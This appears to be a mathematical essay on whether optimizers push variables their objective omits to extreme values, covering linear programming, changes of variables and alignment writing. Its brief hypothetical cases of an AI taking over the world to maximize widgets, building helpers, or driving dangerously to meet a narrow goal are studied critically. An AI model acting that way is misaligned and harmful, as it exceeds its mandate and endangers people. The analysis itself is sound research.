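# Why whether a variable counts as extreme depends on how the world is parameterized

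## What does the claim about extreme values say?

An optimizer is any procedure that searches a set of options for the one that scores highest on some measure. A route planner is an optimizer, and so is an AI system that picks whichever plan it predicts will best achieve its goal. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns the gap between the measure designers write down and everything they care about. According to a short argument about that gap that has become a standard reference, when an objective includes only some features of a situation, strong optimization will tend to push the other features to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about some of those features. The argument resembles a mathematical theorem about lists of numbers, but it is a claim about the world.

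The best-known wording of the claim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that Edge.org published in November 2014. Lanier argued that fears of an AI takeover repeat an old religious pattern, and that the real danger is devices such as cheap assassination drones, whoever or whatever controls them. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) answered that the concern is about machines that make very good decisions in the service of a badly specified goal, not about machines waking up. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one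 of those variables, they may hate the solution. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which someone gets exactly what he asked for.

Nearly every word of that sentence needs unpacking, and a small example helps.

### A baker with ten kilograms of flour

A baker has 10 kg of flour and puts x kilograms into bread and y kilograms into cake. The pair (x, y) is the decision vector, the list of numbers the baker sets directly. The possible pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). This triangle is the feasible set, also called the constraint set. The objective is the score the baker wants to maximize.

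The plan (3, 3) is an interior point, because the baker can change both amounts a little in any direction and still have enough flour. The plan (5, 5) is on the boundary, because it uses up the flour and so rules out some small changes. The three corners are the vertices, the only points of the triangle that are not mixtures of two other points in it. The plan (5, 5) is not a vertex, because it is half of one corner and half of another. Each variable also has a range. Cake flour runs from 0 to 10 across the triangle, so it is at an end of its range only at 0 or 10.

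Being on the boundary is different from being at the end of the range, though the two are easy to confuse. At (5, 5), the baker is on the boundary, but both amounts are at the midpoints of their ranges.

Now suppose that the objective is only the amount of bread. The best plan is (10, 0), so cake, which is not part of the objective, drops to zero. This is an example of Russell's claim with n = 2 and k = 1. Cake drops to zero because it uses the same flour as bread. If the baker instead had 10 kg of bread flour and 10 kg of cake flour, and neither could be used for the other product, the feasible set would be a square rather than a triangle. Every plan with x = 10 would then get the top score, whatever the value of y.

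This makes "unconstrained" an awkward word for what Russell had in mind. *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection* (2016) follows the standard usage, in which an unconstrained problem has no constraint set and allows any list of numbers. A variable that was unconstrained in that sense would have no largest or smallest value to be driven to. The cake flour went to zero because a constraint tied it to the bread. Russell must mean that the objective does not depend on the variable, so "unmentioned variable" is a safer name.

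"Extreme" is also ambiguous. In the bakery example, it can only mean at the end of the range. In ordinary speech, it means something closer to bizarre or alarming, which doesn't describe a baker who makes no cake on a Tuesday.

Russell's "often" can't be checked as stated, because he does not specify a population of optimization problems over which to count. The frequency also seems to depend on how ambitious the objective is. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that makes widgets. Building them efficiently yields 15, inventing better methods yields 30, dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world yields vastly more. Taking over the world looks attractive if the goal is to make as many widgets as possible, but if the goal is 15, it seems the AI can just do its job and leave everything else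 roughly as it was.

The post's title casts doubt on that comfort, and there is a familiar reason for it. Suppose an agent's only task is to get at least four buckets of water into a cauldron, with no credit for a fifth. If the simple plan works with probability 99.9%, building a crowd of helpers to refill the cauldron if something goes wrong might raise this to 99.99%. An agent that maximizes the probability of success will build the helpers. So a modest target does not guarantee modest behavior, though this example does not show that extremes are the rule.

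### The theorem in the background

Much of the claim's authority comes from a result in linear programming, which is optimization where the objective is a weighted sum of the variables and each constraint limits a weighted sum of them. The task is to maximize c·x = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The bakery example with the triangular feasible region has this form, with constraints x + y ≤ 10, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

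Morrison's *Linear programming* states the result in a form that a computer can check, and several people submitted solutions in June 2026 with the help of automated provers. If the weights c are not all zero, every maximizer lies on the boundary. If the feasible set is also non-empty and bounded, at least one maximizer is a vertex. People usually call the second statement the fundamental theorem of linear programming.

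The best plan must lie on the boundary because any interior plan can be improved. From an interior plan, a small enough step t in the direction of the weights c stays feasible and raises the score by t(c₁² + … + cₙ²), which is positive. For example, suppose bread earns 3 per kilogram of flour and cake earns 2. The plan (3, 3) scores 15, and adding 0.1 times the weights gives (3.3, 3.2), which scores 16.3.

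Every point of a bounded feasible set of this kind is a weighted average of its vertices, and the point's score is the same weighted average of the vertices' scores. The plan (5, 5), for example, scores 25, halfway between the 30 of the all-bread corner and the 20 of the all-cake corner. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so some vertex always scores at least as high as any other plan.

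Less of Russell's claim follows from this than one might expect, because the theorem requires a linear objective. For a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, *Mathematical Analysis Volume II* (2023) shows only that a maximum exists, and it can be in the interior or on the boundary. The textbook's method is therefore to compare the flat spots in the interior with the best points on the boundary. If the baker's regulars want a particular balance, and the score is −(x − 3)² − (y − 3)², then the best plan is (3, 3), which is well inside the triangle and leaves some flour unused.

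Ties weaken the result further. In the bakery with two separate flours, the vertices (10, 0) and (10, 10) are both optimal, but so is (10, 4.7). The theorem guarantees that an optimal vertex exists, but not that a given optimizer will return one. The simplex algorithm, the classic method for such problems, moves from vertex to vertex, so it ends at one. Interior-point methods approach from the inside and tend to settle in the middle of the tied edge, with y = 5. Whether the unmentioned variable ends up at an extreme can therefore depend on which algorithm is used.

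The most important gap remains even when the optimum is unique. If we maximize x over a diamond-shaped feasible set with corners at (0, 5), (5, 0), (10, 5) and (5, 10), the only optimum is (10, 5). This is a vertex, as the theorem guarantees, but y equals 5, the midpoint of its range from 0 to 10. We can call the step from "the optimum lies at a corner or on the boundary" to "the variables the objective omits take extreme values" the corner-solution argument. The diamond shows that this argument is invalid as it stands, though it works for some feasible sets, such as the triangle.

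### From lists of numbers to outcomes

An AI system acting on the world is very different from a baker filling in two numbers. The text that most openly extends the claim from simple cases to AI systems is a technical report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) starts from an old proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognize positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, then have a more capable system produce as many of them as possible. Soares objects that such a system would mostly produce huge numbers of easily made animatronics that trigger the recognizer. He describes the possible outcomes along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth.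 Nearly all of human experience sits in a small region of this space, where the objects are about two meters tall and matter morally. The number of objects is highest when they are small, and the smallest devices that can mimic a smile have little moral worth.

Soares brings in linear programming only at this point. He cites the vertex theorem, then says that "for intuitively similar reasons" the optimal solution to a goal tends to lie on a vertex, edge or hyperface (a flat piece of the boundary) of the "possibility space". He then uses Russell's sentence as support.

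After MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the paper and invited discussion, one reader questioned the wording of this passage. The draft used "tends to" in both halves of the claim, for linear programming and for goals in general. The reader pointed out that the first half is a theorem, while the second uses a much weaker sense of "tends" and reaches a much weaker conclusion, since lying on a hyperface is a far weaker condition than lying at a vertex. Soares agreed to reword it. The later version calls the first half a theorem, but it also adds vertices to the second half, which had mentioned only an edge or hyperface. If anything, this brings back the stronger conclusion.

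A vertex of a cube fixes all three coordinates at the ends of their ranges, while a face fixes one coordinate and leaves the other two free. Soares describes Hibbard's system as pushing toward "the hyperface of maximum count", but this only restates that the system maximizes count. It implies nothing about the objects' size or moral worth. The smiling objects are tiny because of a trade-off Soares had already described, that a given amount of matter yields more objects if each one is smaller. That is a quite plausible claim about physics and manufacturing, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

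Other writers on alignment call the broader pattern "edge instantiation". They claim that for most objectives people might try to formalize, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space that is a "weird extreme" from our perspective. Being at an edge is a geometric property, while being weird depends on human expectations, and neither implies the other. The account also covers variables that the objective includes. In one stock example, a version of the sorcerer's apprentice, an agent floods a workshop because its objective keeps rising with the amount of water, so that 4,000 buckets count for more than four. The flood is therefore not an instance of Russell's problem, which concerns the n − k variables missing from the objective.

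Later work made the move to outcomes more formal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources in which a person cares about L attributes of the state, while the agent's reward depends on only J of them, where J < L. An attribute is a numerical feature of the world, not a number the agent sets directly. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which indefinitely optimizing any such incomplete reward drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low, which is more precise than saying this happens "often". *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this model and finds that partial or complete catastrophe remains possible even when the agent cares about all the same attributes as people do. Both models, however, take a finite list of attributes as given.

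An everyday example shows the problem with that starting point. Someone tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, but forgets to mention speed limits, acceleration, traffic rules or the passengers' survival. In ordinary driving these omissions do little harm, because the omitted variables either barely change or vary together with what was requested. But a fast enough optimizer leaves the ordinary range, and the passengers may well die.

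This is a good warning but a surprisingly messy example of "unmentioned variables go to extreme values." Speed probably does rise to whatever the car and the road allow. The number of traffic violations does not reach its maximum, because the fastest drive breaks only the rules that would slow the car down, and breaking as many as possible would make it arrive late. Survival is binary, so it is not obvious what an extreme value of it would be. The objective also doesn't mention tire wear, noise in the villages along the way, or the average of the two.

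Designers also cannot assume that their list of variables is complete. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to evolve an oscillating circuit. He writes that in a simulation containing every feature people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator. On real hardware, it used the printed tracks of its motherboard as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines, a possibility nobody had included in the list of variables.

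In the baker's problem, the two amounts of flour and their ranges were given. Any smooth relabeling of the same plans leaves the boundary where it is, but it can change which variables are at the end of a range. For an agent that acts on the world, even what should count as a variable isn't settled, so it is unclear how much of the claim about extreme values still holds.

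## Which facts about an optimum survive a change of variables?

Instead of recording bread flour x and cake flour y, the baker could record the total flour used, t = x + y, and the difference, d = x − y. The plan (5, 5) then becomes t = 10, d = 0. The bread and the cake are the same as before, but t is at its maximum, while x and y were both in the middle of their ranges.

A change of variables like this one only relabels the options, so some facts about the best option can't depend on it. Other facts clearly do, and which ones do depends on how general a relabeling we allow.

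### What each kind of relabeling preserves

The most permissive rule for a change of variables is that different plans must get different labels. Suppose a map T takes each old label p to a new label T(p) and gives T(p) the same score as p. Every plan then keeps its score, so the best plans are still the best. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe use this to solve a problem in whichever variables make it easiest, then translate the answer back. In one of their examples, the goal is to minimize x₁/x₂ + x₃/x₁, where all three variables are positive and x₂/x₃ + x₁ ≤ 1. This problem is not convex, and a local optimum of a nonconvex problem need not be global. Writing each variable as e raised to the power of a new variable makes the problem convex, which guarantees that any local optimum is global.

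Very little else survives when any relabeling is allowed. We could swap the labels of the plans (3, 3) and (10, 0) and leave the others alone. If the baker wants as much bread as possible, the best plan is still to put all the flour into bread, but its label is now (3, 3), well inside the triangle.

To rule out such tricks, suppose that T and its inverse are both continuous, so that nearby plans get nearby labels and nearby labels belong to nearby plans. Then T sends boundary points to boundary points. This follows from invariance of domain, a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912. A set is open if it contains a small ball around each of its points. By the theorem, if T maps an open set in n-dimensional space continuously and one-to-one into n-dimensional space, then the image is also open.

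If p is an interior point of the feasible set F, some small ball B around p lies inside F. By Brouwer's theorem, T(B) is open, and it lies inside T(F), so some small ball around T(p) is feasible in the new description. T therefore sends interior points to interior points. The same argument for the inverse map shows that no boundary point can become an interior point.

A continuous change of variables can still create or remove corners. For example, multiplying each point (x, y) of the disc of radius 1 by r/max(|x|, |y|), where r is the point's distance from the center, turns the disc into the square [−1, 1]². The boundary point (0.707, 0.707), where the disc's edge is smooth, becomes the corner (1, 1).

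Smooth maps with smooth inverses preserve more, including stationary points, where the score is flat to first order. By the chain rule, the gradient in the new variables is the old gradient times an invertible matrix of derivatives, so one is zero exactly when the other is. This can fail if the inverse isn't smooth. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2024), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, give the example x = w³, which is smooth and one-to-one but whose inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. If the score is x itself, it has slope 1 everywhere, but as a function of w it has slope 3w², which is zero at w = 0. A search in w can stall there, even though x = 0 is not a stationary point of the original score.

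Smooth maps with smooth inverses also preserve the type of a corner. Joyce (2009), in *On manifolds with corners*, describes the surroundings of a point by k variables that can only increase from zero and n − k variables that can move either way, and calls k the depth of the point. In a square, an interior point has depth 0, a point partway along an edge has depth 1, and a corner has depth 2. *Global Analysis* (2026) derives the invariance of depth from linear algebra. The directions in which one can move both forward and backward, at least to first order, form a flat space of dimension n − k. The derivative of the map is an invertible linear map that carries this space to its counterpart at the image point, so the dimension stays the same. A disc has no points of depth 2, so no such map can turn it into a square.

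A smooth relabeling can still ruin convexity and create new vertices. Suppose the baker rolls all dough to the same thickness, cuts each kind into a square sheet, and records the sides of the sheets. In suitable units these are a = √x and b = √y. The constraint x + y ≤ 10 becomes a² + b² ≤ 10, and the triangle becomes a quarter of a disc. The plan (5, 5), once a mixture of the all-bread and all-cake plans, is now about (2.24, 2.24), a point on the arc, and no mixture of two other feasible points equals it. Meanwhile, halfway between the all-bread and all-cake labels there is now (1.58, 1.58), which leaves half of the flour in the sack. (The square root has infinite slope at zero, but √(1 + x) bends the edge in the same way and is smooth on the whole triangle.)

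An invertible affine map preserves convexity and vertices. In an affine map, each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. If T(p) = Ap + b with A invertible, then T(θp + (1 − θ)q) = θT(p) + (1 − θ)T(q). Both T and its inverse therefore send mixtures to mixtures, so a point that is not a mixture of others stays that way. The ledger of totals and differences is an affine relabeling, and (5, 5) is not a vertex in either ledger.

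To preserve whether a variable is at an end of its range, we need a different restriction: each new variable must depend on a single old one, and must always rise with it or always fall with it. For example, a car's mileage per gallon is highest exactly when its fuel use per kilometer is lowest. If uᵢ = hᵢ(xᵢ) and hᵢ is strictly increasing, then xᵢ reaches its maximum over the feasible set at p exactly when uᵢ does. If hᵢ is strictly decreasing, a maximum of xᵢ becomes a minimum of uᵢ, which is still an end of the range.

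| Change of variables | Preserves | Can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Any one-to-one relabeling | which options are optimal | boundary and interior |
| Continuous, with continuous inverse | the above, plus boundary and interior | stationary points, types of corner |
| Smooth, with smooth inverse | the above, plus stationary points and depth of corners | convexity, vertices |
| Affine and invertible | the above, plus convexity and vertices | which variables are at an end of their range |
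| Separate, strictly monotone rescaling of each variable | which options are optimal, and which variables are at an end of their range | convexity and vertices, and the boundary if the rescaling jumps |

The last row doesn't continue the sequence above it, which matters for the corner-solution argument. The vertex theorem from linear programming concerns vertices, which affine maps preserve, while its supposed consequence concerns ends of ranges, which separate rescalings preserve. A map of both kinds can only change the unit and zero point of each variable, as in switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. So anyone who infers "the variables are extreme" from "the optimum is a vertex" has already chosen a particular list of variables, though not necessarily their units.

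### A disc and a square

Suppose we want to maximize x over the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. The best point is (1, 0), where x is at its maximum and y is in the middle of its range. We can rotate the disc by 45 degrees by changing variables to u = (x − y)/√2 and v = (x + y)/√2. The feasible set is still a disc, u² + v² ≤ 1, and each variable still runs from −1 to 1, but u and v are both about 0.707 at the best point. The best point is on the boundary of the disc in both descriptions, but in the new one neither variable is at an end of its range.

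In more dimensions, a rotation can bring the best point's values well below 0.707. In a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, it can give the best point the value 0.1 in every variable, though each variable ranges from −1 to 1. Skewed variables can produce low values even in the disc. If the two variables are y and y + 0.01x, the best point has the values 0 and 0.01.

The same trouble arises for sets with corners, which the disc lacks. On the square [−1, 1]², the objective x + y has its unique optimum at the vertex (1, 1), where both variables are at their maximum. The variables u = x − y and v = 2x − y describe the same square, since x = v − u and y = v − 2u recover the old ones. At the optimum, u = 0, the middle of its range from −2 to 2, and v = 1, in a range from −3 to 3. The feasible set is now a long, thin parallelogram and the optimum is still one of its vertices, but neither variable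 is at an end of its range.

The square gives some reason to consider x and y more natural variables than 2x − y, since one of them is constant along each edge. But this reason doesn't generalize well. The disc has no edges. In the bakery's triangle, the two edges that meet at the all-bread corner are "no cake" and "no flour left over", so by the same reasoning the natural variables there are cake flour and total flour, not bread flour.

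### Why no variable has to be at an end

The disc and the square are instances of a general fact. Let K be a closed, bounded, convex set in n dimensions, with n at least 2, and suppose K doesn't fit inside a flat slice of lower dimension. Then for any point p on the boundary of K, we can choose n linear variables that together describe every point of K, such that none of them is at an end of its range at p.

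A linear variable is a weighted sum of the original coordinates of a point q, a·q = a₁q₁ + … + aₙqₙ, so we can identify it with its list of weights a. A set of n such variables is a valid description when their lists of weights are linearly independent, because their values then determine q.

The normal cone N at p is the set of all weights a such that a·q ≤ a·p for every q in K. The variable with weights a is at its maximum at p exactly when a is in N, and at its minimum exactly when −a is in N. To avoid being extreme at p, a variable therefore needs weights outside both N and −N.

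These two sets share only the zero vector. If a nonzero vector a and its negative −a were both in N, then a·q would equal a·p for every q in K, so K would lie in a hyperplane.

Some weights also lie in neither set. Because K is convex and p is on its boundary, some flat surface touches K at p and leaves all of K on one side, which gives a nonzero a in N. (Boyd and Vandenberghe point out that in a convex problem, a nonzero gradient at the optimum gives such a surface.) With at least two dimensions, we can move a continuously to −a without passing through zero, along a path that starts in N and ends in −N. Both sets are closed, meaning that they contain all their limit points, so if together they covered the whole path, some point on it would lie in both. Only zero lies in both, and the path avoids zero, so some weight on the path lies in neither.

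Finally, since N and −N are closed, any weights close enough to a point in the gap are also in the gap. Any ball around that point, however small, contains n linearly independent weights, and these are the variables we wanted.

For the square at (1, 1), N consists of the weights with no negative entry, −N of those with no positive entry, and the gap of those with mixed signs. The earlier examples x − y and 2x − y have weights in this gap. For the disc at (1, 0), N is only the ray of positive multiples of x, so nearly every linear variable is away from both ends of its range there. The result also holds without convexity, which the proof used only to find a nonzero a in N. If there is none, every nonzero weight is already in the gap.

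So the smallest number of variables at an end of their range is always zero. The depth of the point determines the largest number, at least for smooth descriptions. Suppose a variable is at an end of its range at a point of depth k. It can't change to first order along any direction in which one can move both forward and backward, since otherwise one of the two moves would take it past that end. Its gradient is therefore perpendicular to an (n − k)-dimensional space, so it lies in a k-dimensional one. The gradients of the variables in a smooth description are linearly independent, so at most k variables can be at an end there. At most one variable can be extreme at the edge of a disc, and at most two at the corner of a square. The map that pushed the disc out into a square exceeds this limit, with both variables at their maximum at what used to be an ordinary edge point, but only because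 it isn't smooth there.

No variable is extreme at an interior point in any continuous description. If p is interior, then by Brouwer's theorem there is a small feasible ball around T(p), so every new variable can go both up and down from there. When the baker's regulars want 3 kg of each, no continuous relabeling of the plans makes any variable extreme at (3, 3). The distance from (3, 3) is at its minimum there, but it cannot be one of two continuous variables that label the plans around that point, because the angle that would have to go with it has no value at (3, 3).

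This lets us define the boundary of a convex set without choosing particular variables. A point is on the boundary exactly when *some* linear variable is at an end of its range there. But the corner-solution argument requires that the variables people happened to list be among those at an end.

One dimension is the exception, because a continuous one-to-one map on an interval must always rise or always fall, so it sends endpoints to endpoints. The proof above fails here because every path along a line from a to −a passes through zero. If the only choice is a speed between 0 and 100, then 100 is extreme in every continuous description of it. I suspect much of the intuitive appeal of the claim about extreme values comes from picturing one variable at a time, but the exception doesn't cover a system that sets many variables jointly.

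### Where the boundary itself gives way

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a map preserves the boundary only when the map is one-to-one, continuous in both directions, and between spaces of the same dimension. Common optimization tricks break each of these conditions.

Adding a slack variable, which records how much of a constraint remains unused, changes the dimension of the problem. The baker's constraint x + y ≤ 10 becomes x + y + s = 10 with s ≥ 0, where s is the flour left in the sack. Boyd and Vandenberghe list this among the standard ways to rewrite a problem as an equivalent one. But the feasible set is now a flat triangle in three-dimensional space. The plan (3, 3) becomes (3, 3, 4), and changing only the last entry to 4.1 breaks the equation. By the usual definition, then, every plan is on the boundary. We can restore the old boundary by considering only small changes that keep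 the equation true. Otherwise, "the optimum is on the boundary" is uninformative, because it holds for any problem with an equality constraint.

Squaring removes a boundary instead. To enforce x ≥ 0, one can write x = v² and let v be any number. Minimizing x then means minimizing v², which has its minimum at v = 0, in the middle of the line, where the slope is zero. The map isn't one-to-one, since v and −v give the same x, and it folds the line at the point that corresponds to the old boundary. *On Squared-Variable Formulations* (Ding and Wright, 2023) traces the trick back decades and lists its drawbacks, which include loss of convexity and false stationary points. The false points come from the chain rule. If F(v) = f(v²), then F′(v) = 2v·f′(v²), which is zero at v = 0 even if f′(0) is not.

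For example, the minimum of (x − 1)² over x ≥ 0 is at x = 1. Substituting x = v² gives (v² − 1)², which is flat at v = −1, 0 and 1. The middle point corresponds to x = 0, where the original score has slope −2 and a small increase in x would improve it. The second derivative at v = 0 is −4, so that point is a local maximum. Ding and Wright prove that, for nonnegative variables in general, a point passes the second-order test for a minimum in the squared variables exactly when its counterpart passes a slightly weakened second-order test in the original ones. They also found methods based on squared variables surprisingly competitive with standard ones.

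Writing a positive variable as an exponential puts its endpoint at zero infinitely far away on the new scale. For example, a statistician who needs a positive standard deviation σ can write σ = e^u and search over all values of u. At σ = 0.001, u is about −6.9, and at σ = 0.000001 it is about −13.8. If σ = 0 is feasible and best, no value of u corresponds to it, so the search keeps lowering u forever. *Writing models for optimization*, from an older manual for the statistical software Stan, suggests that searching over σ directly can be much more efficient, because the optimizer can then approach zero without heading for −∞.

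Angles such as compass bearings have no ends because they form a circle, where a small turn to either side always leads to another bearing. Due north appears to be at the end of the range if we number the bearings from 0 up to 360, and due south does if we number them from −180 up to 180. Each numbering is one-to-one, but it jumps where we cut the circle. In the first numbering, 359 and 1 are far apart as numbers even though the bearings are only two degrees apart. An optimizer that picks due north therefore hasn't picked an extreme bearing, even if the numbering puts north at the end of the range.

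### What a smooth description does to a search

Squares and slack can be combined in the bakery example. If bread flour is a², cake flour is b² and leftover flour is c², the only remaining constraint is a² + b² + c² = 10, which describes a sphere. A sphere has no edge, so the plans that were on the boundary of the triangle now lie on a surface without one. A plan that uses some of both flours and leaves some over corresponds to eight points on the sphere, one for each choice of signs, while the all-bread plan corresponds to only two.

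Levin and colleagues study such descriptions in general. They define a lift as a smooth map from a smooth space onto the feasible set, and they let several points map to the same option. A point is best exactly when its option is best, because the map reaches every option and each point has the same score as its option. The first row of the table therefore also holds for relabelings that aren't one-to-one.

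Local optima survive a change of variables less reliably. Every point that stands for a locally optimal option is itself locally optimal, but a locally optimal point can stand for an option that isn't. They prove that this cannot happen at a given point, for any continuous objective, exactly when the lift is open there, meaning that it maps every neighborhood of the point to a neighborhood of the option. In one of their examples, the feasible set is a curve that crosses itself, and the lift separates the two strands, so two points stand for the single option at the crossing. One of these points can look like a local optimum because the score gets worse in both directions along its own strand, even though it improves along the other strand.

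The condition for stationary points is stricter. The lift must be able to move an option in exactly the directions the feasible set allows. The directions given by a smooth map's derivative form a linear space, so each one comes with its opposite. At an edge, the feasible set allows moves inward but not outward, so the two sets of directions can't match. Levin and colleagues conclude that any smooth lift of a set with an edge creates false stationary points for some linear objective.

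The sphere provides examples of these. Suppose again that bread earns 3 per kilogram of flour and cake earns 2, so the score is 3a² + 2b². On the sphere, the score is flat at the all-bread plan, the all-cake plan and the plan to bake nothing, but the last two are not stationary in the triangle. Near the all-cake plan, the score on the sphere is 20 + a² − 2c². It rises if the baker shifts some flour to bread, but only with the square of a, so a search that uses only slopes finds no way to improve the plan there. A second-order test, which also checks curvature, detects the rise, and Levin and colleagues prove that for this lift such a test always removes the false points.

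Their results also cover neural networks, where the lift maps a setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Drawing on earlier work, they conclude that the lifts used in practice are not open everywhere. Training can therefore settle at weights that are locally optimal even though the function they compute is not locally optimal among functions. Another setting of the weights that computes the same function might still allow progress.

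Matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, is a smaller but more concrete case. Earlier researchers had found that gradient descent got stuck at a suboptimal answer when they factored the matrix one way, but not when they factored it slightly differently. Levin and colleagues trace the difference to the lifts, because only one of them preserves local optima and stationary points in the region that the algorithm explores. A real search may therefore return different options under different relabelings, even though the best option stays the same.

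## When must an optimum lie on the boundary, whatever the variables?

The vertex theorem from linear programming requires a linear objective and a feasible set with flat sides, and a change of variables can destroy both. A weaker theorem holds without either condition. Suppose the feasible set F is compact, which means closed and bounded when each option is described by n numbers, and the score f is continuous on F and smooth in its interior. If f has no stationary point in the interior, then F contains at least one best option, and every best option lies on the boundary.

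The proof extends the one for linear objectives. A best option p exists because F is compact and f is continuous. If p were interior, the gradient g at p would not be zero. Moving from p to p + tg, for a small enough t > 0, would stay inside F and raise the score by t|g|², up to an error that shrinks faster than t. So p would not be a best option.

The result doesn't depend on the variables used in this proof. Smooth changes of variables with smooth inverses preserve compactness, the boundary and stationary points, so if the premises hold in one set of variables, they hold in any other set reached by such a change.

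The premise is that from any interior option, some small feasible change raises the score. This wording also covers cases that the calculus version misses. The score x³ has zero slope at x = 0, but a small increase in x still improves it, so 0 cannot be the best option if it is interior.

The converse fails, because a stationary point can be a minimum or a saddle. If the baker's regulars dislike the plan (3, 3), the score might be (x − 3)² + (y − 3)². Then (3, 3) is stationary and interior but is the worst plan in the triangle. The best plans are the all-bread and all-cake corners, which both score 58.

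### A room at 21 degrees

The theorem does not apply when the objective's target can be reached in the interior of the feasible set. Suppose a controller sets a heater's power h, from 0 to 3 kilowatts, and a window's opening w, from 0 (shut) to 1 (wide open). The room settles at 5 + 8h − 6w degrees, and the score is minus the squared distance from 21 degrees. Two kilowatts with the window shut reaches the target, and so does 2.375 kilowatts with the window half open. The second plan is interior, and the score is flat there and cannot be improved by any small change.

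With a heater that reaches only 1.5 kilowatts, the room can't get above 17 degrees, which is below the target. No feasible plan is stationary, and the best plan is full power with the window shut. So whether the optimum is on the boundary depends on both the objective and what the controller can do.

A second, much weaker preference can remove the stationary points too. If the score with the 3-kilowatt heater falls by 0.1 for each kilowatt used, a plan is stationary only if the slopes in w and h are both zero. The slope in w is zero only at exactly 21 degrees, where the slope in h is −0.1. No plan is stationary, so the optimum must now be on the boundary. The best plan is to shut the window and run the heater at just under 2 kilowatts, which gives about 20.99 degrees. This puts the window at an end of its range, but most people shut their windows in winter anyway.

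### Why linearity cannot be the premise

Near any point that isn't stationary, we can choose variables that make a smooth objective exactly linear. Since linearity, exact or approximate, depends on the choice of variables, it can't explain why an optimum must lie on the boundary whatever the variables.

Suppose the objective f has a nonzero slope in x₁ at the point p. We can use f as the first new variable, u₁ = f(x), and keep the others, so that u₂ = x₂, …, uₙ = xₙ. The determinant of this map's matrix of derivatives is the slope of f in x₁, which is not zero at p, so the map has a smooth inverse near p by the inverse function theorem. In the new variables, the objective is u₁. If the slope in x₁ is zero at p, some other slope is not, and we can use that variable instead.

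Even the thermostat's score is linear in suitable variables near any plan that misses 21 degrees. No smooth relabeling with a smooth inverse can make the objective linear and non-constant near a stationary point, because such a relabeling preserves stationary points and a non-constant linear objective has none. So saying that the objective is linear near a point amounts to saying that the point is not stationary and that suitable variables have been chosen. Morrison's statement rules out stationary points by requiring that the weights c are not all zero, since c is the gradient everywhere.

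A change of variables that makes the objective linear may also curve the boundary of the feasible set. Suppose the baker faces diminishing returns, so that the score is √x + √y and the best plan is (5, 5). If we instead record the side lengths of the dough sheets, a = √x and b = √y, the objective becomes the linear function a + b, but the triangle's straight edge becomes an arc, as before. The optimum is an even split in both descriptions.

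Linearity does help when the feasible set is convex in the same variables, because any local maximum is then a global one, as Morrison's statement also includes. If an option q scored higher than p, the score would rise steadily along the line from p to q, so p would not be a local maximum.

### What the boundary consists of

In the baker's problem, the amount of flour in the sack sets the boundary. A real agent is limited by the laws of physics, its money and materials, the time before a deadline, and its skill at finding and carrying out plans. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, users' finite attention and the space on the screen set the boundary for a recommendation system.

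Some of these limits can change. Conservation of energy is fixed, but a budget can grow, and an agent can learn to do new things. Suppose an agent's feasible set grows from F to G, and the old optimum p now lies in the interior of G. If the objective has no stationary point in the interior of G, then p is no longer optimal, because some small change that the agent can now make improves on it. If the goal is to make the room as warm as possible, replacing the 3-kilowatt heater with a 10-kilowatt one raises the best achievable temperature from 29 degrees to 85. If the goal is to keep the room at 21 degrees, the best temperature is 21 degrees with either heater.

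This seems to be the most useful form of the boundary theorem for thinking about AI. It implies that behavior that was optimal for a weaker system may stop being optimal for a stronger one with the same objective, though it doesn't imply that the optimum is bizarre at any given level of ability.

### Most of a large set is near its boundary

Most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies near its boundary, which is easy to miss because we tend to picture sets in two or three dimensions. In a cube with n variables, each running from 0 to 1, a point is at least 5% of the width away from every face only if every variable lies between 0.05 and 0.95. These points form a smaller cube of side 0.9 and volume 0.9ⁿ, so the share of the volume within 5% of a face is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

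| Number of variables | Share of the cube within 5% of a face |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 99.997% |

A point picked uniformly at random from the 100-dimensional cube will almost certainly be near the boundary, even though no optimizer chose it. On average, ten of its 100 variables will be within 5% of an end of their range.

Scaling any n-dimensional convex set by 0.9 around an interior point leaves 0.9ⁿ of its volume, so in high dimensions nearly all of the volume lies in the outer shell, even if the set has no corners or flat faces.

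These percentages depend on the description. "Within 5%" requires a metric, a rule for distances, and "share" requires a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets. An affine change of variables multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so it preserves the share of the set outside the shrunken copy, but a curved or uneven change can alter that share. Suppose we stretch each of the 100 variables so that the middle 90% of its old range takes up 99.99% of its new one. The same options lie on the boundary before and after the stretch, but the options that had at least one variable within 5% of an end filled 99.997% of the old cube and fill only 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, of the new one.

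### Lotteries have a linear structure of their own

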